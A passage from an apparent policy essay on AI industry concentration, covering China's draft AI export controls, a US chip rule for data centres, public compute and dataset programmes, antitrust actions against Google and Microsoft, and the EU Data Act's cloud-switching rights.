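The first condition affected no Chinese model when the draft came out. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites Epoch AI's estimate that training the largest had taken about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the limit but twice the EU's threshold. Only four Chinese models, including Kimi K3, had 2 trillion weights or more. The top-ten condition could cover many others, because the draft does not name a ranking and allows several kinds, including rankings by usage, so a cheap, popular model of middling ability might qualify.

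The draft exempts AI technology that is already public, so the controls would not affect K3's weights or people who hold a copy. Publishing a new model, however, would count as an export, for which the commerce ministry promises an automatic licence. Its answers to journalists, reprinted in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), describe a system in which companies can essentially export as soon as they report. Foreigners could also go on using restricted models through an API or an app, but running one on servers abroad would need a licence.

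Part of the system is already in force. Since 16 October, exporters of the listed technologies have had to register with the ministry first. etnet's *玉淵譚天：DeepSeek及MiniMax已完成開源和海外授權使用* (2026) relays a Chinese state media report that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another developer, registered and completed open releases within a week. The consultation closed on 15 November, and on 3 December Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the rules as a proposal.

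The rules have caused very little delay so far, but they give the Chinese government advance notice of each important release and a simple way to stop one. It could make an automatic licence discretionary without a new procedure. Shivam warns in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that Indian companies building on DeepSeek or Qwen now face uncertainty about future releases.

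The rules may do little about misuse. They would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code that adapts to escape detection, if it is good enough to attack critical systems, and require a licence for technology that finds software flaws above a certain standard. It is unclear which rule would cover a general model such as GLM-5.3. If it counted only as a flaw-finding tool, an automatic licence could let its developer publish it at once. ChinaTalk also says companies have an incentive to publish large models before the rules become final, and that some might design models with just under 2 trillion weights. A developer that rushes a release to avoid the rules has less time to test the model.

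An American rule about chips may affect China's open models more than anything either government has said about openness. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule on data centres that rent computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. The rule requires a licence to supply the chips if those companies would get more than a set amount, which The Vanguard USA puts at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. 750 H100s running all year at 40% of their top speed perform slightly less than 10²⁵ operations.

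Chinese developers also have chips in China, so the rule will not stop them from training large models. But if it slows them down, the best open models will fall further behind. Defenders would get more time to repair software, and customers of American closed models would have a weaker alternative to bargain with.

### Public computing power and data

Other policies target the parts of the industry that stay concentrated even when model weights are open. Most of these carry little risk of misuse, because they spread power without publishing a model.

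Public computing programmes target the cloud layer. Under its national AI programme, India had made about 38,000 AI chips available by 2025 at an average subsidised price of 65 rupees an hour, then about 75 US cents. A startup using 1,000 of them for three months pays about $1.6 million, compared with $5.5 million at $2.50 an hour. The subsidy makes it much cheaper to train or host a modest model, and the government can require safety tests in return.

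Europe's largest public AI supercomputer is JUPITER, in Germany, which has about 24,000 Nvidia chips and cost roughly €500 million. If it spent a year training a single model, it could perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, around 60% of Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train Grok 4, but it divides its time among many scientific projects. In 2025 the EU announced a €20 billion fund for several sites with about 100,000 chips each.

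None of this reduces concentration in chips. India and Germany bought mainly from Nvidia, so their programmes add to its sales while giving customers an alternative to Amazon and Microsoft. A government that wanted to reduce concentration in both chips and cloud computing could reserve part of its budget for other chipmakers, though researchers would have to use less mature software.

Governments can support open models by helping to create shared datasets. France's culture ministry supported Common Corpus, a public collection of about 2 trillion tokens from books, newspapers, code and other texts that people may lawfully share. That is about an eighth as much text as the open model Apertus was trained on. Common Corpus will not replace the largest laboratories' private data, but it saves each small developer from clearing the rights again. The people who build a public dataset can also leave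 out dangerous biological information from the start.

### Competition law and the right to move

Competition law has had its clearest effect on how AI products reach users. In September 2025 an American judge, Amit Mehta, barred Google from making exclusive deals to distribute its search engine, browser or Gemini assistant. He had earlier found that Google illegally maintained a monopoly in search, partly through deals that cost it $26.3 billion in 2021. Google must also share some search data with competitors. It may still pay for a prominent place on people's phones, as long as the contract doesn't exclude rivals. A small company with an open model therefore has to outbid Google or persuade people to install its app.

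Antitrust cases over tying can take longer than an AI company can wait. Slack complained to the European Commission in 2020 that Microsoft was bundling its Teams chat program with Office. In September 2025 the Commission accepted Microsoft's promise to sell Office without Teams for up to €8 a month less. A similar complaint about an AI assistant in Word might lead to a good decision, but one that arrives several generations of models too late.

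Regulators have done less about exclusive cloud deals. In January 2025 staff at the Federal Trade Commission, a US competition authority, reported on OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft and Anthropic's partnerships with Amazon and Google. The cloud companies had invested more than $20 billion, and the developers had to spend much of it on their investors' services. The report did not lead to a ban on such terms. OpenAI negotiated an end to Microsoft's exclusive position, and in November 2025 it signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon. A small developer may lack the bargaining power that OpenAI's value gave it. The US Justice Department's inquiry into the Hugging Face purchase is a chance to act before a merger, when remedies are easier.

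The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes using competition law to encourage more open models. The leading American laboratories want an antitrust exemption so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation. The proposal would grant the exemption only to laboratories that commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model passes an independent risk evaluation. This targets the supply of base models, which most of the other measures barely affect, and it would still work when a company no longer has a commercial reason to publish. But a laboratory could decline, or publish models too weak to compete with its closed models. An exemption also makes it easier for rivals to cooperate on things other than safety, so a regulator would have to watch them closely.

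Rights to switch providers also apply to cloud services. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires cloud companies to help customers leave, normally within 30 days after a notice period of at most two months. From 12 January 2027, the companies may not charge for switching, including for transferring the data. Google dropped some of these fees for European customers before the law required it.

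At a typical price of 9 cents per gigabyte, moving Kimi K3's weights to another cloud would cost about $140, while moving 5 petabytes of a company's own records would cost $450,000. The law removes this large cost for big customers, but they still have to pay to rewrite software that works with only one cloud. The law also doesn't give users of a closed model any right to the model itself.
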